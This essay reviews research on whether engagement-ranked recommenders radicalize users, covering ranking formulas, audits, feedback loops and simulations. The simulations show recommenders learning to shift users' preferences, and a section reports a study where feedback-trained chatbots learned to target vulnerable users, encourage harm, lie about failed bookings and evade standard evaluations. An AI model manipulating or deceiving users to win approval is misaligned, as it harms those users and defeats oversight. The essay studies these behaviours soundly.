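# Do engagement-optimized recommenders radicalize their users? The evidence and the dispute

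## The claim that recommenders radicalize, and how it can be tested

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders the items a platform shows each user. YouTube uses one for its homepage and the suggestions beside each video, and TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and X use them to build their feeds. These systems rank items largely by predicted engagement, meaning the clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares each item is likely to draw from a particular user. Since 2018 journalists and researchers have argued over whether this kind of ranking radicalizes people, that is, moves them toward extreme views. Some attribute much of the viewing of extreme content on these platforms to recommendations (the algorithm-driven account), while others attribute most of it to people who already wanted such content (the demand-driven account).

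### How engagement ranking works

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that people in the field know a lot about how recommenders work, though public debate often treats them as black boxes. Their basic design is much the same across platforms.

The software begins by gathering candidates. X, in the description that accompanies its code, lists two sources: posts from accounts the user follows, and posts retrieved from a global pool. Further stages narrow the candidates down. On Instagram, according to Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, a paper by engineers at Meta, the late ranking stage scores a few hundred posts each time a user requests the feed. The score is a weighted sum:

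$$s(c) = \sum_j w_j \, p_j(c)$$

Here $c$ is a candidate post, $p_j(c)$ is a model's estimate of how likely this user is to take action $j$ on it (like it, reply to it, watch it for a set number of seconds), and $w_j$ is the weight the company attaches to that action. The models learn from records of past behaviour. The post with the highest score goes to the top. Real systems are built around this sum but add filters and other adjustments, and Instagram also multiplies some groups of terms together.

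The predictions included in the sum vary by platform. *From Features to Transformers* (2025) describes LinkedIn's baseline feed model, which combines predictions for likes, comments, shares, votes, clicks and "long dwell" (lingering on a post). Twitter's 2023 formula apparently left out dwelling. Narayanan approved of the omission in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, arguing that people linger over trash they would never choose to share.

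In 2026 X (formerly Twitter) released much more of its ranking code, including the weights for different signals, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Social Media Today, relaying a Business Insider reporter's reading of that code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, about 1 for a repost, about 5 for a reply, and −234 for a report to moderators. Suppose X ranks three posts for one user based only on likes, replies and reports. The example below uses the reported weights with invented probabilities.

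| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.150 |
| News article | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.023 = 0.127 |
| Angry political post | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.0005 | 0.02 + 0.40 − 0.117 = 0.303 |

The angry post ranks first by a wide margin, although this user is five times as likely to like the photo. For another user, whose chance of reporting the angry post is 0.002, its score falls to −0.048 and it ranks last. No term in the sum refers to politics, accuracy or extremity, so any effect the ranking has on political content comes through the predictions and the weights.

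Something like the first case seems to have happened on X. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reports a post by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who wrote that angry replies had caused people to see more of what provoked them, and that the reply predictor was the largest contributor to "ragebait" in the feed. He added that X no longer favours replies in that way. This is one executive's post, and ragebait is not the same as extremism, but Bier could see the internal numbers.

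Meta sets Instagram's weights by an automated search that tries out settings on live users and keeps those that do well on a few top-level metrics, so angry posts could rank high without anyone at the company deciding that they should. The radicalization dispute matters beyond social media because, if the harm is real, it is a case of blind optimization, in which a process keeps whatever raises a measured score and no one intends the side effects.

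Reading a recommender's code cannot settle whether it radicalizes users. Twitter published its code in 2023 but, for privacy reasons, withheld the trained models and the user data behind them. Narayanan thinks the data matter much more than the code. Two models that learn from the same data with different algorithms will behave more alike than two that use the same algorithm on different data.

### Tufekci's essay and the reply to it

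The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci popularized the claim in a New York Times essay on 10 March 2018. She had searched YouTube for political material during the 2016 election and noticed that the recommended videos were always more extreme than what she had looked for. CJR's *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization* (2018) reproduces her comparison of YouTube to a restaurant that keeps loading our plates with sugary, fatty food until our tastes adjust and we want more of it. She thought YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalising instruments of the 21st century". She suggested that the motive was commercial, because YouTube depends on advertising, advertising needs attention, and extreme material seems to hold attention.

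Tufekci did not present this as a controlled study. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, a Fortune report published the next day, called the exercise unscientific but noted that a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar conclusions a month before. Tufekci also relied on Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who wrote a program to collect YouTube's recommendations after searches for "Trump" and "Clinton". The recommendations favoured whichever candidate the program had searched for, which is a bias, but favouring a mainstream candidate does not make a video extreme. The recommendations were also unpersonalized, whereas the worry is about what YouTube shows people whose habits it has recorded.

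The claim grew stronger as it spread. *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine*, excerpted by the Social Science Research Council, sums up a version in which YouTube nudges people to more and more extreme content, and political content can lead them down "rabbit holes" to conspiracy theories or white supremacist propaganda. A rabbit hole is roughly a sequence of recommendations that grows narrower or more extreme as the user follows it, though researchers define it differently. Journalists found people who described their own lives this way. One was David Sherratt, who appeared in a December 2018 Daily Beast article. He came to YouTube for video game clips as a loosely liberal fifteen-year-old and became prominent in the men's rights movement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used the radicalization claim in a general argument about machines that optimize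 the wrong thing.

The demand-driven reply is that people seek out extreme videos because they already hold extreme views or are curious about them. They find these videos through searches, subscriptions and links on other sites as well as through recommendations, and on this account they would have watched much the same things without a recommender.

Noah Smith, an economics writer, argues for this reply in Noahpinion's *The YouTube Nazi Panic was just another moral panic*, comparing the YouTube stories to the 1980s panic over Dungeons & Dragons. A young man who watches right-wing videos as he turns to the right may simply have been exploring ideas that already attracted him. Smith is right that such stories cannot isolate a cause, but they can't rule one out either, and a personal account from someone like Sherratt is at least evidence that the path exists.

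### Exposure, consumption and attitude

Researchers use the word "radicalization" for studies of three different outcomes, which causes much of the confusion in this literature. Exposure is what the recommender shows a person, and consumption is what the person then watches or reads. Attitude is what the person believes or would support, and only a change in attitude is radicalization in the ordinary sense.

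Researchers usually measure exposure, consumption and attitudes in different ways. They measure exposure with audits, which test a recommender from outside by recording what it shows under set conditions, often using sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users. They measure consumption with panel studies, which record the real browsing of recruited people over months. Measuring attitudes requires asking people about them more than once.

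Suppose an audit finds that a tenth of the suggestions beside ordinary political videos lead to extreme channels. A sock puppet that always clicks on a suggestion will soon reach one, but a person may scroll past such suggestions for years, so the audit result alone doesn't show how much extreme material people watch. Inferring suggestions from viewing is also unreliable. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that panel researchers typically see the videos people clicked on and not the ones YouTube offered them. A panel with little extreme viewing is compatible with a sidebar full of extreme suggestions that people ignored.

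The step from consumption to attitude is just as uncertain, and far fewer researchers have tried to measure it. People watch extreme videos to mock them, to research them, or because a friend has borrowed their account, which is how Smith came to have alt-right clips in his own history. (His recommendations, he reports, stayed full of music and how-to videos.)

To measure attitudes, Chandio and Nithyanand (2025), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, surveyed 1,100 US adults in August 2021 and again in August 2022, and obtained their YouTube histories for the year between. For each of two political issues from a list of five, participants rated, on a seven-point scale, four statements about supporting illegal or violent action on behalf of their own side. The researchers labelled a person "more extreme" if the larger of their increases on the two issues was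 more than one standard deviation above the average, which works out at about 1.45 points. This label applied to 158 people, or 14.4%. After the researchers dropped everyone with fewer than 50 recorded videos, 52 of them remained, to compare with 286 people whose scores had moved about as much as the average.

The 52 people whose attitudes hardened over the year had watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance. This is an association between viewing and attitude, and the comparison did not test how much recommendations contributed to either. The group's exposure to both kinds of language also fell over that year, which fits poorly with a simple pattern of escalation. The average rise of 0.47 points does not show that the sample as a whole was radicalizing, because it is an average of the larger of two changes, which would be above zero even if answers varied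 at random from year to year.

### The missing counterfactual

A man might watch one video attacking immigration on Monday and have watched ten by Friday, half of them reached through YouTube's suggestions. On the algorithm-driven account, he would have stopped at one without the suggestions, so the recommender caused nine views. On the demand-driven account, he would have searched for the other nine anyway, so it caused none. He might also have found fifteen by himself if the suggestions hadn't distracted him with football. His browsing record is identical in all three cases. They differ in the counterfactual, which is what the same user would have seen or done under a different recommender or none, and nobody can observe that directly.

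Ordinary statistical comparisons do not solve this problem, because the man's history and his recommendations affect each other. Each click becomes part of the history the models use for their next predictions, and the resulting recommendations influence his next click. Chen and colleagues report that on Instagram, the predicted chance that a user will like a post has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often that user has liked posts before. Both accounts predict that heavy viewers of extreme content will get more extreme recommendations, so finding this pattern does not show which account is right. The loop also prevents researchers from calculating effects from the formula. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four, and Narayanan warned that their reach could grow by less or more than that, depending on the user and the tweet.

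Hosseinmardi and colleagues argue that auditors cannot blame the recommender just because an account that clicks only on recommendations ends up with a partisan diet. They also need to know that an otherwise identical user who ignored the recommendations would have ended up with a less partisan one. Conventional audits lack this comparison, so the researchers built it using automated accounts that replay real people's viewing histories and then diverge. Their results favoured the demand-driven explanation. The histories date from 2021 and 2022, after YouTube's 2019 changes to its recommender, so the study did not test the system Tufekci was describing.

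Any estimate also depends on what the engagement-ranked feed is compared with. Researchers might use a chronological feed, a page without suggestions, or a feed ranked by some other measure. These comparisons measure different effects, so their results may differ.

The estimate also depends on whose behaviour it covers. Hosseinmardi and colleagues sorted 24,871 viewing histories into types. About 66% were almost entirely centrist, and 1.12% consisted mostly of far-right content. If a recommender had a large effect on people in or near the far-right group and none on anyone else, the average effect across all users would be close to zero. If the share held, a study of 1,000 people would include about eleven from that group.

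### Deciding what counts as extreme

To measure movement toward extreme content, researchers must first label the content, and they usually label whole channels. Hosseinmardi and colleagues took channel labels from earlier work and gave every video on a channel the same partisan score, on a scale from far left to far right. This makes it practical to label hundreds of thousands of videos, but a cooking video on a far-right channel then counts as far-right, while a white nationalist's guest appearance on a mainstream talk show does not.

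Teams also use different categories. Among the studies Smith reviews, Munger and Phillips (2019) set out to classify far-right videos. Hosseinmardi's earlier browsing study (2021) separated "anti-woke" content from right and far-right content, while Chen and colleagues (2022) counted visits to "alternative" and "extremist" YouTube channels. Chandio and Nithyanand ignored the channel's politics and scored the words in each video's title and transcript for anger, grievance, negativity, and talk of power, in-groups, and out-groups. By that method, a calm lecture on racial hierarchy might score lower than a furious complaint about an airline.

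A viewer who moves from a far-right channel to an angrier anti-woke commentator has become more moderate on a left-to-right score, has not changed in a study that puts both channels into one "problematic" category, and may have become more extreme by the language markers. Averaging can make extreme viewing look centrist. If left-wing channels have negative scores and right-wing channels positive ones, someone who splits their time between the far left and the far right averages out near zero. A partisan score also misses conspiracy theories that belong to neither side, which is one reason Hosseinmardi and colleagues re-ran their analysis with a separate "anti-establishment" score.

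Tufekci's original claim does not fit any of these labels well, because it was relative. She wrote that people get content more extreme than what they started with. If recommendations led a viewer from cat videos to partisan cable news, that would support her claim, but it would not show up in a count of visits to extremist channels.

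## Why an engagement optimizer might push users toward extremes without intent

The best-known explanation of how a recommender could radicalize people by accident comes from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), as part of his argument about machines that optimize the wrong thing. Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms That Change Us* reproduces much of the passage. Russell writes that recommenders typically maximize click-through, the probability that users click on the items they are shown. He thinks such a system does better by changing people's preferences to make them more predictable than by showing them things they like, because a platform can feed predictable users items they will probably click on. People with more extreme political views are more predictable, he says, so an algorithm that learns how to get more reward will learn to modify the user's mind. He lists the resurgence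 of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences.

Russell uses the story to illustrate a wider thesis, which Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) summarizes. He argues that nobody can write a reward function (the score a machine maximizes) that includes and correctly weights everything people care about, so a machine will sacrifice whatever its score omits, including, in a recommender's case, the user's politics.

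### Five premises

Russell tells this as one story, but it combines five claims, and it is possible to accept some of them and reject others.

1. The recommender is optimized for engagement.
2. Extreme content, or users with extreme views, yield more engagement.
3. Training finds and exploits this fact without anyone intending it.
4. Users shift toward extremes as a result.
5. The total harm is large.

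Premise 1 is broadly true of the large platforms. Premise 5 depends on how many people shift and how far, which theory cannot settle. Most of the theoretical work is about premises 2 through 4.

Russell gives little support for premise 2. He says die-hard centrists may have their own category of irresistible articles but that it is hard to imagine what it would consist of, which is a guess. Predictability also isn't quite what the argument needs, because a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and worth nothing to the platform. A valuable user is one who clicks very often on some kind of item that the platform can supply. A person who opens 40% of far-right videos and 1% of everything else fits that description, but so does someone who opens 40% of knitting videos. The argument works only if extreme politics is unusually good at producing heavy clickers and recommendations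 can move people into that group.

The premise also covers two situations. If ordinary users already click on extreme content more than on moderate content, a recommender will show it to them immediately and gains nothing by changing them. If only users with extreme views click on it heavily, the recommender gains by first making other users' views more extreme. Russell's argument is about the second situation, in which the recommender's behavior depends heavily on how far ahead it optimizes.

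### The next click and the next hundred

A short-horizon recommender (the technical papers say "myopic") picks the item with the best predicted engagement right now. A long-horizon recommender picks items to maximize engagement over a whole sequence. In symbols, the long-horizon system maximizes

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward (say, 1 for a click and 0 for none) from the item it shows $k$ steps from now, $H$ is how many steps ahead it counts, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later clicks count. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next click matters, and the system is short-horizon.

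X and Instagram score posts with a weighted sum that is short-horizon in this sense, since each term is the chance that the user takes a particular action on that post. But *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend toward optimizing long-term engagement, with notable work by YouTube and Meta. Engineers usually do this with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error and can credit an action for rewards that arrive much later.

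An invented example shows why the horizon matters. A user clicks on 10% of moderate items and 6% of extreme ones, but after seeing 20 extreme items, the user clicks on 15% of extreme ones. A short-horizon recommender always shows moderate items because their click rate is higher at the start, so it gets 10 clicks over 100 items. A long-horizon recommender can show 20 extreme items at 6%, for 1.2 clicks, and then 80 more at 15%, for 12 clicks, which makes 13.2 in total.

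After $N$ items, the long-horizon recommender has $1.2 + 0.15(N - 20)$ clicks and the short-horizon one has $0.10N$. The two are equal at $N = 36$, so shifting the user loses clicks if they will see fewer than 36 items and gains clicks if they will see more.

All of this depends on the 15%, which is made up. The table shows what happens when only that number changes.

| Click rate on extreme items after the shift | Clicks over 100 items | Items needed before the shift pays |
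| --- | --- | --- |
| 9% | 8.4 | never |
| 11% | 10.0 | 100 |
| 12% | 10.8 | 60 |
| 15% | 13.2 | 36 |
| 20% | 17.2 | 28 |

If 20 extreme items raise the user's interest in them from 6% to 9%, that interest has grown by half, but the recommender still has no reason to show them. Even if interest does rise to 15%, other details can remove the incentive. If more than about 27% of users get annoyed by the 20 items they mostly didn't want and leave for good, the extreme route loses clicks on average. Or if the recommender values a click on each successive item 5% less than a click on the one before ($\gamma = 0.95$), the extreme route is worth 1.83 and the moderate route 1.99, so the long-horizon system also stays with moderate items.

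The arithmetic isn't specific to politics. If "extreme" is replaced with "opera", it describes a recommender that turns people into opera fans. Long-horizon optimization rewards shifting people's tastes in whatever direction brings more clicks, and premise 2 is the argument's only basis for claiming that this direction is toward extremes.

### How a short-horizon recommender can drift

Suppose the short-horizon recommender serves the same user, and a friend sends the user links to 20 extreme videos. The user's click rate on extreme items rises to 15%. Once the recommender has updated on these clicks, it ranks extreme items above moderate ones and keeps doing so. It did no planning and did not start the change, but it now supplies extreme videos that the user may never have searched for. The initial rise in clicks fits the demand-driven account, and the continued supply of extreme videos fits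 the algorithm-driven one.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, analysed loops of this kind mathematically. They represent a user's interest in an item by a number $\mu$, positive for interest and negative for dislike, and let each showing change it. In the version they simulated, the user clicks with probability $\phi(\mu) = 1/(1 + e^{-\mu})$. A click moves $\mu$ by a small amount $\delta$, and an ignored showing moves it by the same amount the other way. The average change per showing is therefore

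$$\delta\,(2\phi(\mu) - 1)$$

For an item with a positive $\delta$, a user at $\mu = 0$ clicks half the time, and interest does not change on average. At $\mu = 1$ the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest rises by an average of $0.46\delta$ per showing, which makes the next click more likely. At $\mu = -1$ interest falls by the same amount on average, so small initial leanings grow.

Jiang and colleagues call interest degenerate when its distance from the starting point grows without limit, and they prove that this happens under mild conditions. The weaker version of the result holds if interest above some threshold always has some chance of rising and interest below it always has some chance of falling. If each change in interest is also bounded in size, and interest far enough from zero drifts outward on average by more than some fixed amount, then interest moves to one extreme and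 stays there.

Their simulated recommender chose 5 items out of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. Under two standard algorithms that mix proven items with some experimentation, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five most self-reinforcing items. Even random recommendations led to degeneration, though slowly. The best remedies they found were continuous random exploration and a pool of items that keeps growing, so that no item has to be shown endlessly. Exploration can also backfire when the recommender already has accurate estimates of the user's interests, because random picks may help it find the most self-reinforcing items sooner.

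"Degenerate" here means narrow and strong, not necessarily politically extreme, so a user who ends up with five woodworking channels counts. Jiang and colleagues also conclude that the user's own dynamics determine whether interest degenerates at all, and that the recommender can only speed up or slow down the process. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, argue for talking about feedback loops instead of the more popular terms, because the evidence for those is mixed.

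Companies also keep replacing their recommenders with versions that score better, and this can reward long-term effects on users even when each recommender is trained only for short-term results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for an algorithm's effect on its own inputs. If engineers judge a recommender by how well it predicts clicks, it can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if the behaviour would raise the score, and hidden if the learner nevertheless behaves as though the incentive did not exist. A short-horizon learner normally doesn't register the later effects of its choices, so its incentive to change users stays hidden.

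Researchers tested whether learners act on an incentive to raise their future rewards, using a game in which a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now and costs a full point in the next round. A learner that counts only the present reward should always defect, and ordinary learners did. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. It regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the top 20% and randomly varies their settings. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, giving up present reward for future reward. The reward was unchanged and each learner still trained only on its present reward, but selection between learners favoured those whose earlier cooperation had raised their later scores.

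An A/B test, in which a company gives two groups of users different versions of a product and keeps the one that does better, is also a selection loop. Krueger and colleagues did not study A/B tests, but the invented user above shows how the same thing could happen in one. Version A shows only moderate items, while version B begins with 20 extreme items and continues with more. A wins a 30-item test by 3.0 clicks to 2.7, but B wins a 100-item test by 13.2 to 10. After the longer test, the company keeps the version that changes its users, even if nobody there knows why it won. Meta's automated search for Instagram's weights could select for such shifts in the same way, if the shifts exist and the tests run long enough to detect them.

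One of the learners cooperated even without an outer loop. It used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is, and it counted only the present reward. In three of five runs it cooperated 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it credited its current cooperation with the good reward that cooperating in the previous round had earned. A recommender retrained on its own logs could make the same mistake. If it has shown extreme videos mostly to people whom such videos had already won over, the logs will overstate how much those videos appeal to everyone else.

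Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing an article always raised that type of user's interest in its topic, and users came back more or less often depending on whether they liked the top article. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user. The researchers stress that they built the drift into the environment, so the experiment shows only that population-based training increases it. The increase appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training.

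An audience can also become more extreme by collapsing into one type of user. If moderate users leave and committed ones stay, this happens without anyone in the audience changing. Premise 4 would then be false, but the recommender's logs would look much the same as if it were true.

### Simulated recommenders that shift their users

Two groups have tested whether a long-horizon recommender would find the detour in the worked example by itself. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, simulated users whose preferences are points on a circle, measured in degrees. All users start near 130°. They pick items that match their preferences, with some randomness, and gradually adopt whatever preferences they expect the recommender to satisfy best. The simulation builds in Russell's predictability premise by making users choose less randomly in some regions of the circle, above all around 270°,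 so that a recommender can get more engagement from them there.

They then trained a short-horizon and a long-horizon recommender on these users. They measured engagement and also scored the items users chose against the users' initial preferences and against the preferences the users would have developed under random recommendations. The random recommendations stood in for having no recommender.

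| Recommender | Engagement | Score by original preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty for shifting users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement and concentrated users' preferences in one region far from where they began. The items users ended up choosing were worth nothing by their original standards. The short-horizon recommender moved users in the same direction but less far, as the feedback-loop theory would predict. In the third row, the researchers added the two preference scores to the training objective, and users' preferences shifted less. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement was 30% lower than for the long-horizon system trained without those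 scores, and lower than for the short-horizon one. A company that cared only about engagement would not add the scores.

Carroll and colleagues mainly propose that companies use logs of past interactions to predict how a new recommender would shift users' preferences before they release it. This worked fairly well in the simulation. However, they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they note that not all real settings will have that property.

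*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users range from strong left to strong right, and each starts with a set probability of clicking on items from each source. The strong-left user, for example, clicks on 40% of left-wing items and 10% of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that each item from the opposing side multiplies the user's click probability for their own side by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a cap of 75%. They based this assumption on research that found people can become more polarized when they see a lot of content from the other side.

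They trained the recommender with Q-learning, this time with $\gamma = 0.999$, so that later clicks counted almost as much as immediate ones. For left-wing users it learned a strategy with three phases. During roughly the first quarter of the sequence it showed centrist and left-wing items, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing items, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed left-wing items, which the user now clicked on much more often. For right-wing users it learned the same strategy with the sides reversed. It showed centrist items to the centrist, whom it had no way to polarize. The same phases appeared with four users not used in training.

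Suppose the average factor is 1.2 (an invented figure). Showing the strong-left user four right-wing items then raises their click rate on left-wing items from 40% to the 75% cap. The recommender loses about 1.2 clicks on those four items but gains an average of 0.35 clicks on each later left-wing item, so it makes up the loss after four of them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that recommends ten items at random and then sticks with whichever source has done best, and it earned similar rewards. They consider this alarming because training repeatedly converged on the manipulative policy even though the crude one did about as well. But it also means deliberate polarization earned little extra engagement, even in a simulation built to reward it. On a live platform, with noisy data and millions of items, such a small advantage might be hard to detect in training.

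The simulation is also an odd model of a rabbit hole, because the recommender pushes left-wing users further left by showing them right-wing content. The usual worry is that users are shown increasingly extreme content from their own side. The simulated users also have no beliefs, and only their click rates change.

Neither simulation tests premise 4, because both assume it. The researchers chose how exposure changes a user, then examined whether an optimizer would exploit the change. If Kasirzadeh and Evans had set the average factor below 1, so that opposing content reduced people's partisanship, showing right-wing items to left-wing users would have lost clicks both immediately and later, and the second phase would have had no purpose. Carroll and colleagues' circle has no political labels. If its most predictable region stood for the political centre, the same long-horizon recommender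 would move people toward moderation. These studies show that premise 3 can follow once premises 2 and 4 hold. Finding out whether the assumed effects exist, and how large they are, requires observing real people.

### Language models trained on simulated feedback

Premise 3, that training finds a harmful route to engagement without anyone intending it, is the easiest of the five to test in a controlled way. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested it on chatbots instead of recommenders in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the chatbot's users and rated each reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version,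 and repeated the cycle.

The study used four kinds of conversation between users and a chatbot. In the first, users described a harmful desire, such as drug use or violence, and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them. In the second, they asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. In the third, they asked whether to try something harmful, and in the fourth, they asked political questions.

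The chatbot behaved acceptably before training, apart from some of its advice. Within a few training cycles, it was encouraging drug use and theft and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. It also learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme. The training objective was positive feedback alone. The same happened with several versions of another model family, Gemma-2, including one more than three times as large.

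In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. So for conversations about harmful desires, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users gameable, meaning harmful replies could win them over, and gave those users profiles that hinted at gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. The model learned to identify these users and encourage their harmful desires, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A recommender that behaved like this would have a concentrated effect that an average over all users would miss.

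Attempts to prevent the problem only partly worked. Mixing in safety training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training helped more. In the booking conversations, though, the chatbot then stopped lying and began talking users out of booking, which avoided the error just as well and was harder to spot.

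This is good evidence for premise 3. The behaviour required very little foresight, as the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the behaviour got no worse, which they attributed to a weak training method. The researchers also clearly didn't intend the harm, since they rewarded only ratings. It is harder to say whether the model itself had anything like an intention. When given a private space to reason before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good, but Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

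The experiment provides much less evidence about the other premises. The researchers wrote the gameable users, so the experiment cannot show how many real people reward a chatbot for encouraging them in something harmful, though Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough. In the political conversations, the model learned to agree with views that users already held, and no user's views changed. The training changed what users did only in the advice conversations, and the researchers call that set-up unrealistic. Chatbots also differ from recommenders in that they can write a new reply for each person instead of choosing among existing items.

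### The question on the Effective Altruism Forum

Zach Freitas-Groff, posting as zdgroff, challenged Russell's argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021). He had no doubt that a sufficiently sophisticated system could do what Russell described, but he was surprised by the claim that it was already happening. Making people more predictable seemed hard to him, and he expected any gain to be lost in the noise or tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. He asked whether anyone had evidence, especially empirical evidence.

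He also distinguished changes in preferences from changes in information, which the worked example does not separate. Suppose a recommender shows someone a channel they had never heard of, and they go on to watch all its videos. Optimizing for future engagement worked, and the person learned that the channel exists and changed their behaviour, but their preferences may be unchanged. The jump from 6% to 15% could reflect this kind of discovery, and a click log would not distinguish it from a change in preferences. Freitas-Groff read Russell as claiming that algorithms change what people want even when their information stays the same.

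The replies did not contain the missing evidence. One commenter said they had become considerably more worried because Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications, which suggested at least some planning ahead. But they could not tell from Facebook's paper whether a short-horizon method would have done as well, and the paper was about sending notifications, not users' preferences. Another commenter compared recommenders to news organizations, which seem to have made some of their viewers more extreme, although much of the evidence for that is also anecdotal.

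At least one study has tried to measure the effect on a real platform. HackerNoon's *Ensuring Ethical AI* reproduces a paper whose researchers analysed more than 50,000 Amazon customers and found that it had become harder over time for them to change their preferences. The researchers caution that their method of selecting customers makes it difficult to generalize to all Amazon users. The findings also concern shopping rather than politics, and a preference can become harder to change without becoming more extreme.

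Commenters on another forum post, *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, argued about whether it matters if the algorithm does this "intentionally". One doubted that any deployed model has goals, and thought intent was irrelevant if changing users' preferences is a good strategy for scoring well in training. Another suggested dropping the word and asking why training selects one model over another. This commenter guessed that even if extreme political content did not make people's views more predictable, training would select the same model, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term.

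If that guess is right, Russell's mechanism is unnecessary. Platforms would show extreme content because people click on it today, and any lasting change in users would be a side effect that played no part in selecting the model. Users could be just as badly off, but shortening the recommender's horizon would not help.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the same comparison to define tampering. A recommender exploits tampering if its learned policy differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. They could make that comparison because their users were simulated. A platform can shorten its recommender's horizon and see what changes, but it cannot train on a population whose preferences stay fixed.

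## Audits that follow recommendations with automated accounts

An audit tests a real platform's recommender with invented users, whereas the simulations by Carroll and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh and Evans invent both the recommender and its users. Researchers create accounts, or browsers that the platform treats as separate visitors, and usually give each one a history by having it watch or like chosen items. Each one then follows a fixed rule, such as always playing the next suggested video, while software records what the platform recommends. The researchers then label the recorded items and compare them between accounts, between feeds, or between the start and end of a chain of recommendations.

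### Comments and recommendations on 349 channels

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first large quantitative audit of radicalization on the platform. They collected 330,925 videos from 349 channels and sorted the channels into four groups. The Intellectual Dark Web (85 channels) was made up of academics and podcasters, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discuss subjects like race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. The Alt-lite (112) denied being white supremacist but entertained related ideas, and the Alt-right (84) openly promoted ideas such as a white ethnostate. The other 68 were media channels, such as Vox and GQ, included for comparison. Two of the researchers labelled most of the channels by hand, agreed on about 76% of them, and settled the rest by discussion.

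The paper contains two bodies of evidence, which people often treat as one. The first is a record of which videos real users commented on over more than a decade. The second is a map of YouTube's recommendations in the summer of 2019, which includes no real users.

The data covered more than 72 million comments by almost 6 million people. The researchers took people who had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos in a given period and checked whether they later commented on Alt-right videos. In 2017, this group had about 1.25 million people. Roughly 12% of those the researchers could still trace in 2018 had commented on an Alt-right video by then. That was more than 60,000 people, or about 5% of the original group. People who had commented only on the media channels were much less likely to comment on Alt-right videos later. Fewer than 1% of them commented on three or more,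 compared with 3% to 4% of the Intellectual Dark Web and Alt-lite commenters.

Roughly 40% of those who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the two milder groups' videos. The share of Alt-right commenters who had started out on media channels never rose above 6%.

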